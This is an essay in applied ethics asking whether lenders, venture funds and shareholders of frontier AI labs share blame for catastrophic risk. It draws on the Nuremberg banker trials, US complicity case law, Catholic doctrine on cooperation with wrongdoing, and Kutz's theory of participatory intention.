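# Are the Financiers of Frontier AI Labs Complicit in the Risks the Labs Impose?

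## Complicity, and how frontier AI labs are financed

Frontier AI labs are companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This work costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and investors have provided much of that money. Many researchers, including people who run the labs, think a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control or help someone kill on a huge scale. If a lab wrongs people by exposing them to such a catastrophe, do those who pay for the work share the blame?

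Philosophers call an agent complicit if it shares blame for a wrong that another agent commits, because of its own relation to that wrong. The principal is the agent who commits the main wrong, in this case the lab. A financier is anyone who supplies capital, whether by gift, by loan or by buying new or second-hand shares.

### What complicity is

A bank might lend money to a factory knowing that the factory will poison a river. The factory's managers would do the poisoning, and any blame the bank carried would come from its link to what they did. If the bank had drawn up the plan and ordered the managers to carry it out, it would be a principal too.

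A neighbour who saw the waste pipe and told nobody may also be to blame, but for failing to prevent a harm rather than for complicity in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* retells the philosopher Virginia Held's case of three pedestrians who find a man bleeding in a collapsed building, fail to organise themselves and do nothing. Held blames them, but any blame they carry is for their own inaction, because nobody in the story commits a wrong they could be complicit in. The distinction is less clear for people with a duty to step in. A company director who keeps quiet about the river looks complicit in a way that the neighbour does not, and this matters for investors who hold votes or board seats.

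In common-law countries, a criminal accomplice must generally intend to help or encourage the crime, and merely knowing that a crime is coming is usually not enough. There must also be a crime. Building a frontier model is lawful, so financing it does not by itself make anyone a criminal accomplice. Whether financiers are morally complicit is a separate question.

Complicity is narrower than blameworthiness. A fund manager who lies to clients about a lab's prospects deserves blame for the lie, whether or not the manager has any part in what the lab does. Complicity also does not settle whether someone acted wrongly all things considered. An aid worker who pays a militia's road toll to get food into a starving town helps the militia and is answerable for that. Philosophers call such an act a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but may be justified overall. If the food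 saves the town, few people would condemn the aid worker. Someone can also act wrongly without deserving blame, as may happen when a company has thoroughly deceived an investor.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to assign blame when many people contribute to a wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg and Larry May hold people who do wrong together responsible in proportion to what each contributed, so the leaders of a looting mob are more responsible than the stragglers. Michael Zimmerman instead holds every willing participant fully responsible. If several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a car, each extra person makes the others' pushes matter less, but it would be odd if recruiting more helpers reduced everyone's guilt. Neither view treats responsibility as a fixed total, so holding a financier partly responsible would not reduce the lab's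 responsibility.

In a company with a vast number of shareholders, somebody with ten shares bears almost no responsibility on the proportional view, but full responsibility on Zimmerman's view, provided that owning ten shares counts as taking part. That second result is hard to believe, which is a reason to settle what counts as taking part before arguing about how to divide the blame.

### The charge against the labs

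The strongest form of the charge is that a frontier AI lab exposes everyone alive to a chance of catastrophe that few of them have accepted. Most will never own a share of the profits or have any say in how fast the lab develops AI. Philosophers call exposing people to a chance of harm "risk imposition", and on this view it wrongs people even if none of them is hurt. Anthropic itself warned buyers of its shares about "catastrophic and existential risks to humanity", as quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* (2026).

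The labs answer that the benefits are very large. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. The labs also point to their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company oversees its safety practices. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that has the power to choose most of the company's directors and whose members are to have no financial stake in the company. Defenders of the labs add that rivals would build the same systems anyway, perhaps with less care, so everybody would be in about as much danger if one lab abstained.

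The argument from rivals would be the labs' strongest defense if it were true, because it can succeed even if the benefits do not outweigh the danger. But every lab can make this argument about all the others, which is a reason for some suspicion. Whether the labs do wrong at all is still disputed. What follows assumes that they do only for the sake of argument, and every verdict on a financier depends on that assumption.

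### How money reaches a lab

Companies raise capital as equity or as debt. Equity investors buy shares, which give them part ownership of the company, a claim on whatever it turns out to be worth, and often a vote. The company never has to pay their money back. Lenders get a promise of repayment, normally with interest, and no ownership. Convertible notes are loans that the holder may exchange for shares. Much of Amazon's stake in Anthropic began as convertible notes, which it bought in 2023 and 2024. These entitle Amazon to shares at roughly $2.09 each for one year's notes and $5.05 for the other's, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The public paid $83 a share in November 2026.

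Who sells the shares also matters. In the primary market a company sells new shares and receives the money, while in the secondary market investors trade existing shares among themselves and the company receives nothing. Secondary trading still affects a lab, because the market price influences what the lab can charge for new shares, but the effect is weak.

Five routes account for most of the money. Some is donation. Some comes from venture funds, which pool money from pension funds, university endowments and rich individuals to buy new shares in young private companies. Cloud and chip companies invest in labs that are also their customers. Banks lend. And a lab may float on a stock exchange, selling shares to the general public for the first time in an initial public offering, or IPO. The usual terms look like this:

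| Route | Does the lab receive the cash? | Can the financier withdraw? | What say does the financier get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Yes | No, though a donor can stop giving | None by right; large donors may attach conditions |
| Venture round | Yes, for new shares | Only by finding a buyer, often with the company's consent | Depends on the deal: sometimes votes or a board seat |
| Cloud or chip company's investment | Yes, sometimes in instalments | As in a venture round, except for instalments not yet due | Often no vote, but bargaining power as a supplier |
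| Loan | Yes, once the lab draws on it | On the repayment date, or earlier if the lab breaks the terms | No vote; conditions in the contract |
| Flotation | Yes for new shares, no for shares that earlier holders sell | On any trading day, by selling to someone else | Usually a vote per share, which founders may outweigh |

Frontier AI labs now get little of their money from donations. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help pay for its growth.

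Selling shares in a lab does not withdraw money from it, because the buyer pays the seller and the lab keeps what it originally received. Before Anthropic's flotation, even selling its shares was difficult. Forge, a broker in private companies' shares, told its clients that Anthropic would treat any transfer it had not approved as void. Money does leave a lab when the lab repays a loan, and promised money never arrives if the investor's commitment lapses. For example, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon promised OpenAI in a funding round completed in March 2026 depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

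OpenAI has a revolving credit facility with banks, which lets it borrow up to an agreed limit. It had expanded that limit to about $4.7 billion by that March, and Converge Digest reported that it had not drawn on the facility. The banks had therefore backed OpenAI without lending it any money under the facility. They may still have contributed something, because a company with a credit line can spend the rest of its money more freely.

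### Who finances Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's flotation closed on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion went to the company and roughly $2 billion to existing shareholders who sold in the same offering, so nearly all of the sale was on the primary market. Somebody who bought that week would hardly know whether their money went to Anthropic or to a selling shareholder. Seven chip and cloud businesses (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC) bought another $26 billion of new shares at the same price in a private sale. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News. Before fees, Anthropic raised roughly $117.6 billion from the two sales within days.

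Anthropic's biggest outside owners, Amazon and Google, sell AI models that compete with its own. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, based on the final prospectus. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, counting Google's part of the private sale. At the IPO price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, respectively. Amazon would own 23.6% of the company if it converted the rest of its notes.

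Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power, as Lichtenberg reports. That is more than four dollars for every dollar the two companies have invested in it. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These companies invest in Anthropic, but they also supply its computing power and sell its products for a fee.

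Venture funds came in earlier and hold less. At the IPO price, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock and Bessemer Venture Partners about $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). The funds paid far less for their shares, and Menlo was among the firms in line to make more than ten times its money. Matt Murphy of Menlo described the firm's job as getting dollars back to foundations and endowments, so some of the gains go to students and charities that did not choose the investment. The IPO price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, but by late November the shares had dropped below that price and the valuation to a little over $1 trillion, as The Week reported.

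Very little of this money buys control. Under the terms in Anthropic's filing, ordinary public shares (Class A) carry one vote each, while the strategic partners' shares (Class N) carry no vote except where the law requires one. A company organised by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of disinterested trustees, generally elects and removes the majority of the directors. Amazon could own nearly a quarter of Anthropic and have no vote except where the law requires one. It could sell its shares, which would normally become voting shares for the new owner, or use its influence as a supplier.

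OpenAI is still private. When it reorganised in October 2025, its controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Funding rounds in 2026 will have changed those proportions. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so outside investors have no direct say over who runs the company. The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

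The largest sum came in March 2026, when OpenAI completed a $122 billion round. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank each put in $30 billion. Together with Amazon's $50 billion, part of which was conditional, this made up nine-tenths of the total. In November, OpenAI opened a new round with $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) names SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX among the participants, and reports that OpenAI had originally sought up to $30 billion at a higher valuation. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites a CNBC report that the round had reached $15 billion by 12 November.

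OpenAI will have to raise more money. It has committed over $665 billion to chips and data centres and plans to go public in 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind has no comparable list of backers because it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so anyone who owns Alphabet shares owns part of it.

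If the labs do wrong, it is hard to blame a bank with an unused credit line, a chip maker and a saver whose pension fund bought at $83 in the same way. One question is whether a banker is complicit merely by knowing what a loan will pay for, or only if the banker also wants what the lab wants. The philosopher Christopher Kutz looks instead at whether someone intends to do a part in what a group does together, a test that is hard to apply to a fund that backs two rivals. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade complicity by several factors, including how much the wrong depended on the contribution. By that measure, a lab's first investors may be far more complicit than people who bought its shares on the Nasdaq. Blame is also harder to assign for a risk, because the catastrophe may never happen and informed people disagree about how likely it is. Some investors hope to make a lab safer from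 the inside, or plan to give their profits away. Others sell to avoid complicity, though the sale may change nothing. It is also unclear how much a product's lawfulness excuses those who finance it, and whether blame can pass through a chain of intermediaries to savers who may not know what they own.

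## Bankers who knew what their loans would pay for

Under the Nazis, Dresdner Bank lent very large sums to businesses run by the SS, which also ran the concentration camps. These businesses used large numbers of camp prisoners as workers. Karl Rasche sat on the bank's managing board from 1935 to 1945 and became its spokesman. After the war, American judges at Nuremberg tried him in the Ministries case, so called because most of the defendants had been senior German government officials. The judges had to decide whether a banker commits a crime by making such a loan.

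### Rasche's loans

In their *Judgment* (1949), Judges Christianson, Powers and Maguire started with what Rasche knew. They reasoned that bankers do not approve loans of that number and size without finding out what the borrower wants the money for. They thought it "inconceivable" that so experienced a banker had not known, and they found that he had.

The judges then asked whether lending with that knowledge was a crime. They compared a bank to a merchant who sells supplies to a builder, knowing that the house will be used for an unlawful purpose. A bank sells credit as the merchant sells goods, they argued, and it earns interest without becoming a partner in the customer's business. Such a loan "may well be condemned from a moral standpoint", they wrote, but they were not prepared to call it a violation of international law, and nobody had shown them a ruling that did. They acquitted him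 on that charge.

The acquittal is weak evidence that Rasche did nothing wrong. The judges could punish only what international law already prohibited, and they expressly left room for moral blame. Their comparison with the merchant does little to excuse Rasche. If a builder tells a timber merchant that he is building a prison for people he has kidnapped, and the merchant delivers the timber anyway, most people would blame the merchant.

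Rasche was also charged separately with taking part in the slave-labour programme. On that charge the same judges called the evidence of his knowledge "very unconvincing", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding. Perhaps they meant that he knew prisoners would do the work but not that the SS had seized them illegally, since they noted that employing prisoners does not in itself breach international law. They never stated that distinction explicitly. They also doubted that Rasche was one of the people who really decided on the loans, and added that it would be difficult to convict him even if he had been.

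They did convict Rasche of plunder. On the day in March 1939 when German troops marched into Prague, a director of Dresdner Bank arrived in uniform at a Czech bank, the Böhmische Escompte Bank. Two months later Rasche presided over a shareholders' meeting that cut the Czech bank's capital from 130 million koruna to 32.5 million, then raised it to 100 million by issuing new shares. Dresdner Bank, which had not been a shareholder of record before the invasion, ended up with about 70% of the shares. Under Rasche the Czech bank helped force Jewish owners to hand their businesses to Germans, and by April 1941 these transfers had brought in commissions of about 4.9 million koruna. While negotiating the purchase of a steelworks, Rasche got permission to visit one of its owners, a Rothschild whom the Gestapo was holding in Vienna, and hinted at drastic measures if they did not reach an agreement.

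Rasche was a principal in these dealings because he was taking other people's property himself. The judges also convicted him of belonging to the SS while knowing of its programme to drive people from their homes and farms, and they sentenced him to seven years in prison. But they did not convict him over the bank's credit to agencies that were probably plundering Poland and the Soviet Union, citing their earlier reasoning about loans.

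The judges did not require a banker to want a crime in order to convict him of taking part in it. Emil Puhl, the vice-president of Germany's central bank and a defendant in the same trial as Rasche, arranged for the bank to receive valuables that the SS had stolen from camp prisoners, which came to include wedding rings and dental gold. The judges accepted that Puhl had not started the scheme and that it was "probably repugnant to him", but they convicted him, partly because he had gone beyond his ordinary duties to keep the deliveries secret. This suggests that they let Rasche off because they were unwilling to treat ordinary lending as taking part in the crime, and not because he did not want the prisoners to suffer.

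### Flick's gifts

Friedrich Flick, a coal and steel magnate, gave money to the SS instead of lending it. He belonged to the "Circle of Friends" of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The circle included businessmen and officials, and the businessmen paid into a fund that Himmler could spend as he liked. In September 1943 the banker Kurt von Schröder sent Himmler a list of the circle's gifts, which came to 1.1 million Reichsmarks. Schröder was glad to help Himmler "in his special tasks", according to a letter in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal.

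A different panel of American judges convicted Flick in December 1947. The official *Introduction* to the published record lists three grounds: slave labour, plunder and financial support for the SS. He too received seven years, though the sentence covered all three. His gifts came to about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year. Flick pleaded that he had not known what the SS was doing, and one statement in the trial record describes the payments as meant for cultural purposes. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal replied that he had given Himmler a "blank check", that some of the money had no doubt gone to maintain a criminal organisation, and that it was "immaterial whether it was spent on salaries or for lethal gas".

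Flick's judges found that he and his co-defendant Otto Steinbrinck had not approved of the SS's atrocities and had played only a small part in its crimes. Flick had sheltered a conspirator in the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. He described his membership of the circle as something like insurance. The judges treated his fear as a mitigating factor, but they did not accept that anyone had forced him to pay.

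The two verdicts look backwards. Rasche's judges acquitted him over particular loans even though they found that he knew what the loans would pay for, while Flick's judges convicted him even though he may never have learned what his gifts bought. Shared purpose, the extent to which a contributor wants what the principal wants, does not explain the difference either, because neither panel found that its defendant wanted people enslaved or murdered.

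One remaining difference is that a loan has to be repaid, which makes a gift of the same size the larger contribution, other things being equal. But a borrower who cannot get credit elsewhere may gain almost as much from a loan, and how a factory is financed does not change how many prisoners it holds.

Rasche had also approved Dresdner Bank's gifts of 50,000 Reichsmarks a year to Himmler's fund. His judges did not convict him over them because they saw no evidence that he knew Himmler would spend any of the money unlawfully. Flick's judges did convict him over nearly the same gift to Himmler, because they thought it was enough that he knew what sort of organisation the money was going to. According to *The Flick Trial*, a report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the core of the charge against Flick was that he had supported the SS with knowledge of its criminal activities.

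The judges in Flick's case had the better test for money provided without conditions. Cash is interchangeable, so a gift that covers an organisation's salaries frees its other funds for poison gas. A donor who knows that the organisation murders people is still to blame, even if they earmark the money for its orchestra.

### Is knowledge enough?

The verdicts don't settle whether knowingly helping with a wrong is enough to share the blame for it, or whether the helper must also want the wrong to succeed. Two American appeals courts reached opposite answers within two years of each other.

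In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni had sold counterfeit banknotes to a man who resold them, and prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the final buyer to possess them. Judge Learned Hand threw out the conviction. Peoni knew that the notes would probably be sold again, but once he had been paid, he had no interest in what happened to them. Hand wrote that a helper must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The Supreme Court repeated those words in 1949, and a later court quoted them in *United States v. John Joseph Manna*.

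*Backun v. United States* (1940) concerned a man who sold stolen silverware to a dealer, knowing that the dealer would carry it into another state. Judge John Parker held that such knowledge was enough to make a seller complicit. He argued that someone who sells a gun to a buyer he knows is planning a murder can hardly excuse himself by showing that he charged full price. Rasche's judges had stressed that a bank's interest is an ordinary commercial profit, but on Parker's view that is no defence.

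Apart from purpose, the cases also differ in how direct the dealings were. Backun dealt directly with the man who moved the silver, while Peoni sold to someone who then sold to the person Peoni had supposedly helped. Someone who thinks knowledge is enough could still judge Peoni less harshly for that reason.

The main attraction of Hand's rule is that it doesn't make ordinary traders accomplices. A baker near a concentration camp knows that the guards eat his bread, and a power company knows that the camp has electric lights. If knowledge were enough, they and perhaps every taxpayer would be accomplices. But we can explain why the baker isn't an accomplice without considering what he wants. His bread adds very little to the crime, and the guards would have to eat wherever they worked. A loan to build a workshop for prisoners adds much more, and it pays for the wrong itself.

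Hand's rule has more trouble with people who help for money. A getaway driver who takes his fee in advance may not care whether the robbers find anything in the safe, yet he is plainly complicit. A defender of the rule could reply that the driver at least intends to help the robbers escape, because that is his job. The reply may work for the driver, but it leads to odd results for a bank. A lender whose repayment depends on the borrower's profits has a reason to want the business to do well. Most of Dresdner Bank's loans to SS businesses were short-term and secured, and the bank's officials treated Himmler's guarantee as almost as good as the state's. A bank with that protection could be indifferent to whether the prisoners' work made money. If blame required wanting the business to succeed, good collateral would make the bank less complicit, though it made no difference to the prisoners.

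Knowing what a loan will pay for therefore seems to be enough for some blame, at least when the money pays for the wrong itself. A banker who also wants the wrong done is more to blame. Before assigning blame, Lepora and Goodin likewise ask what a contributor knew or should have known, and they treat a shared purpose as adding to it.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians have worked on the same problem for centuries. They distinguish formal cooperation, in which someone helps because he shares the wrongdoer's aim, from material cooperation, in which he helps without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Alphonsus Liguori, the eighteenth-century theologian whose version became standard, held that material cooperation is permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason for it. The reason has to be weightier if the wrong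 is grave, if the help comes close to the wrongful act, or if the wrongdoer could not easily manage without the help.

The tradition can be strict with unwilling helpers. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no mortal sin by holding the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a woman, so long as the servant acts for fear of ill-treatment or dismissal. The servant does not want the rape, but he helps at close quarters with something terrible in order to keep his job.

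If Rasche did not share the aims of the SS, his loans were material cooperation. The wrong was extremely grave, and the loans went straight to the businesses committing it. The judges saw every sign that the bank had lent for profit, like any other bank, and profit is nowhere near enough to justify such loans. Flick had a somewhat better excuse, since he had backed Hitler's opponent in the 1932 presidential election, knew his telephone was tapped and had grounds to fear Himmler. By this standard, Rasche's loans were harder to justify than Flick's gifts, which is the reverse of how the two panels treated them.

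The Catholic account does not assign weights to its factors, so people who accept all of it can still disagree about a particular loan. Its advantage over Hand's rule is that a banker who does not share his customer's aim still has to justify the loan.

### BNP Paribas and Sudan

Parker would have welcomed a recent American verdict. In October 2025 a federal jury in New York found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping Omar al-Bashir's government commit atrocities in Sudan, and awarded a little over $20 million to three Sudanese victims. The bank had handled transactions for Sudan while the country was under American sanctions. In 2014 it pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

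The victims' claim rested on Swiss law, under which a helper can be liable if he knew, or should have known, that he was contributing to a wrongful act. They therefore did not have to show that anyone at the bank wanted them harmed. The bank had served a government that ran schools and ports as well as militias, so its position resembled Flick's more than Rasche's.

The verdict may be overturned on appeal. BNP Paribas (2026) argued in August that the trial court had seriously misread Swiss law and ignored evidence that Swiss and European law permitted the transactions. The bank says the Swiss and American governments both support its arguments. Several human rights organisations, including ECCHR, have filed a brief supporting the victims. At the end of August the bank was still preparing its reply for the appeals court. That court has also upheld the dismissal of a suit against Deutsche Bank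 by the families of three people killed by Islamic State, according to Law360's *Deutsche Bank Beats 2nd Circ. Case Over IS Banking Claims*. The families' claim required them to allege that the bank took part in a human trafficking venture, and they had not done so adequately. So American courts have not settled on knowledge as the test for a bank's liability.

### Lenders and shareholders of AI labs

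Someone who lends to a frontier AI lab, or buys new shares in one, knows the money is mainly for building and running more capable models. In this respect the money resembles Dresdner Bank's loans more than Flick's gifts, because it pays for the activity critics object to. It is harder to say whether financiers know the activity is dangerous, since informed people disagree about the danger.

The AI case differs greatly from Rasche's because nobody aims at the harm. The SS businesses depended on forced labour, whereas a lab that lost control of an AI system would have failed by its own standards, and its shareholders would have lost their money. If complicity required wanting the catastrophe, no ordinary investor would be complicit. But by the same reasoning the lab would not be guilty of anything either, which suggests that something is wrong with the requirement.

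If a passenger offers a taxi driver double the fare to race past a school, neither of them wants to hit a child. But the wrong lies in driving that fast where children are crossing, and the passenger wants the driver to do that. So it makes more sense to ask whether a financier wants the conduct that endangers people than whether the financier wants anyone hurt. For a lab, that conduct is building very capable systems at a certain speed and with certain safeguards.

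By this measure, shareholders are closer to the passenger than lenders are. A shareholder's gains grow with the lab's success, which depends largely on making its models more capable. A bank earns the agreed interest and fees however capable the next model is, so long as the lab can pay. The banks behind OpenAI's credit line could be as indifferent to its research as Dresdner Bank could be to what an SS workshop produced.

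Many shareholders would sincerely prefer their lab to build powerful models more slowly and carefully. They are like a passenger who is in a hurry but asks the driver to keep to the speed limit. If the passenger knows from experience that this driver always speeds past the school, and hires him anyway, the request does little to excuse the passenger. It shows that he does not share the driver's recklessness, but he is still knowingly paying for it.

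In Catholic terms, a shareholder who wants the lab to race ahead regardless of the danger to others comes close to formal cooperation. The lender and the reluctant shareholder cooperate materially, so they need a reason proportionate to a danger that might kill a great many people. An ordinary financial return is a poor reason, because they could earn money in other ways. Faster medical research would be a much better reason, provided their money made it more likely.

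## Venture funds that back rival AI labs

By September 2026, at least 95 investors had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PitchBook, which tracks private investment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) names Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter among them. PitchBook's shareholder lists include some who bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, so not everyone listed gave money to the labs.

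Venture firms used to avoid backing competitors. A firm typically chose one company in a new field, took a large stake and a board seat, and advised the company. When Facebook went public in 2012, Accel Partners owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on its board. Analytics India Magazine reports that as late as 2020, Sequoia gave up a $21 million stake in Finix, a payments company, because it competed with another company Sequoia had backed. By February 2026 Sequoia, an investor in OpenAI since 2021, was about to invest in Anthropic too, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026).

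OpenAI asked investors in a $6.6 billion funding round not to back Anthropic and several other rivals, but The Information reported that the request was not binding. Sound Ventures had already invested in OpenAI when the chief executives of both labs gave it permission to back Anthropic as well. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said that few large funds want to admit they missed out on both labs. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares backing several labs to buying an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list.

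A fund that owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI wants at least one of them to become enormously valuable, and may not care which. It does not share either lab's wish to beat the other. Such a fund can still be complicit under Kutz's theory, which does not require a participant to want what the principal wants.

### The airmen over Dresden

Kutz (2000) set out the theory in *Complicity*. Its best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, which Kutz considers inhumane and militarily worthless. About 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives a death toll of some 35,000 civilians, though a commission of historians later put the number at no more than 25,000. Just as many people would have died with one plane fewer, so each airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference and had no control over what happened.

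Kutz rejects two conditions for accountability that most people would accept: that we made a difference to the harm, and that we could have controlled whether it happened. If both were required, hardly anyone who flew in the bombing of Dresden would be accountable for the firestorm, which Kutz finds unacceptable. He also rejects the idea that we answer for other people's acts only if we persuaded or forced them to act.

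He starts from what each participant intends. Someone has what Kutz calls a participatory intention if they intend to do their part in something that a group does together. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, explains the idea with Kutz's example of a picnic for which one friend buys the cheese and the other buys the wine. Each is the only author of their own purchase, but both buy for the sake of the picnic and share authorship of it. Similarly, an airman is the only author of his own bombing run and shares authorship of the raid with many others.

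Kutz concludes that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong a group commits, or a harm it causes, is accountable for what the group does. He calls this the Complicity Principle. It applies "independently of the actual difference I make", so the airman's excuse fails. The airman is connected to the firestorm because he set out to do his share of the bombing.

It takes very little for people to act together in this sense. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, thinks people share an intention only if each knows what the others intend and intends the same thing partly for that reason. Kutz agrees that this is true of some activities, such as going for a walk together, where each person has to watch the other's pace. But he generally requires only that the members' ideas of what they are doing overlap, so that some outcome would satisfy them all. They need not want that outcome.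 *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz 2023) gives the example of an airman who still counts as taking part in the raid even though he strongly opposes it and flies because he is threatened with a dishonourable discharge.

Kutz deliberately made the requirement weak so that it would cover people who say they were only doing their jobs. In one of his examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may have doubts about the mines, but takes part in producing them by continuing to work for the company. Another example is Miriam, a pacifist whose research in a university laboratory is funded by the US Defense Department. The technology will probably have military uses, but Miriam insists that she only works in the lab. According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and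 Conditions of Agency*, Kutz replies that we cannot make sense of Miriam's work without attributing the department's goal to her.

Participation alone does not determine how much someone has to answer for. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a later chapter of the book, Kutz calls participatory intention a "threshold condition". The vice-president who has to promote the land mines is more central to the company's activity than the engineer. Accountability also does not always mean guilt for the worst that happened. Levine would not accuse a Dresden airman of homicide, but would think less of one who felt no regret and never examined what he had done.

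### What shareholders owe

Kutz counts shareholders as participants in the companies they own, but says they "have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock". In *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, Smith (2014) quotes and criticises this passage. Kutz still thinks that if a company's accidents injure people and the company cannot pay compensation, its shareholders should cover the shortfall in proportion to their shares.

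Kutz's proposal would be a large change from the usual rule of limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Suppose a lab caused $3 trillion of damage and could pay only $1 trillion. Under the proposal, a fund with 1% of the shares would owe the victims 1% of the remaining $2 trillion, or $20 billion, however little it had invested. The proposal would be less useful after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or claim damages.

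Kutz bases this debt on complicity, because shareholders owe it for intentionally taking part in the company. He therefore uses the word to cover more than shared blame, since someone can be complicit in his sense and owe only repair. But he is writing about accidents, and about companies that people can innocently own. If the engineer is answerable for the land mines, it is hard to see why an investor who knowingly paid for the factory should owe only compensation. Kutz's lenient view therefore applies to investors in AI labs only if building frontier models is an acceptable business that might go wrong. The critics argue that the business itself wrongs people by endangering them.

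### What the funds take part in

Under Kutz's theory, whether a fund is complicit depends on how we describe what the lab and its backers do together. If they are running a profitable company, the fund takes part, but the activity isn't wrong. If they are exposing the public to a chance of catastrophe, the fund seems not to take part, because nobody at the fund or the lab aims to do that. If they are building the most capable AI models they can, the fund does take part, and whether the activity is wrong depends on how dangerous it is.

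"Building frontier AI" seems the fairest description of what a fund does when it buys new shares in Anthropic. The fund is paying for chips, data centres and researchers, and it expects to profit from the better models they will produce. A partner at the fund who says "I only invest" is in much the same position as Miriam.

The lack of any intent to endanger people is also a weak defence. Kutz's principle covers the harm a group causes, not only the wrongs it intends, which is how he can hold shareholders liable for accidents. An airman who meant to drop bombs but not to start a firestorm would still be accountable for the firestorm. So if building these models wrongs people by endangering them, a fund that participates is accountable for the danger.

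A fund can take part in the projects of two rival labs because building Claude and building ChatGPT are compatible goals, even though Anthropic and OpenAI cannot both win. Similarly, a man who pays two taxi drivers to race each other past a school has taken part in the speeding of both, whoever he hopes will win. A fund's indifference to which lab wins is therefore no excuse.

But a fund may want the race less than he does. If it holds equal stakes in both labs, it gains little when one takes customers from the other, and it loses when both spend heavily to keep up. It might welcome a slowdown by both labs more than a single lab's backers would. On Kutz's theory, the fund is still a participant despite that preference, just as the reluctant airman was despite his opinions. But the preference means the fund shares less of each lab's purpose, which is a reason to blame it less.

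### Who chooses the description

Fund managers could truthfully reply that they were spreading their clients' savings across a promising industry, but this description leaves out what a critic objects to. Pauer-Studer argues that accused people should not get to choose how their own acts are described, since they will choose a flattering description. She thinks Kutz's answer to Miriam relies too much on psychology. Kutz says that Miriam could not sustain her story given what she does all day, but some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they could keep it up for a whole career. Kutz agrees that self-deception should not excuse anyone, but Pauer-Studer objects that his theory does not explain why.

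She looks at people's roles instead. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the separate court system that Himmler set up for the SS. Morgen investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders, and persuaded an SS court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He was horrified when he discovered the extermination of the Jews, but he could not prosecute Hitler or Himmler for ordering it. Pauer-Studer considers Morgen complicit, even though it would be strange to say that he intended to do his part in the SS's worst crimes.

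She starts from what a role requires. A basketball player may commit fouls, but someone who rejects the rules altogether is no longer playing basketball. Similarly, a judge has to aim at justice. Morgen claimed to be an ordinary judge upholding the law, but he worked for an institution that made justice impossible, so his claim was incoherent. Even the trial that resulted from his work served Himmler, who wanted to frighten camp commandants out of stealing. In Pauer-Studer's view, people are complicit if they stay in such a post and can clear themselves only by claiming a role the institution makes impossible.

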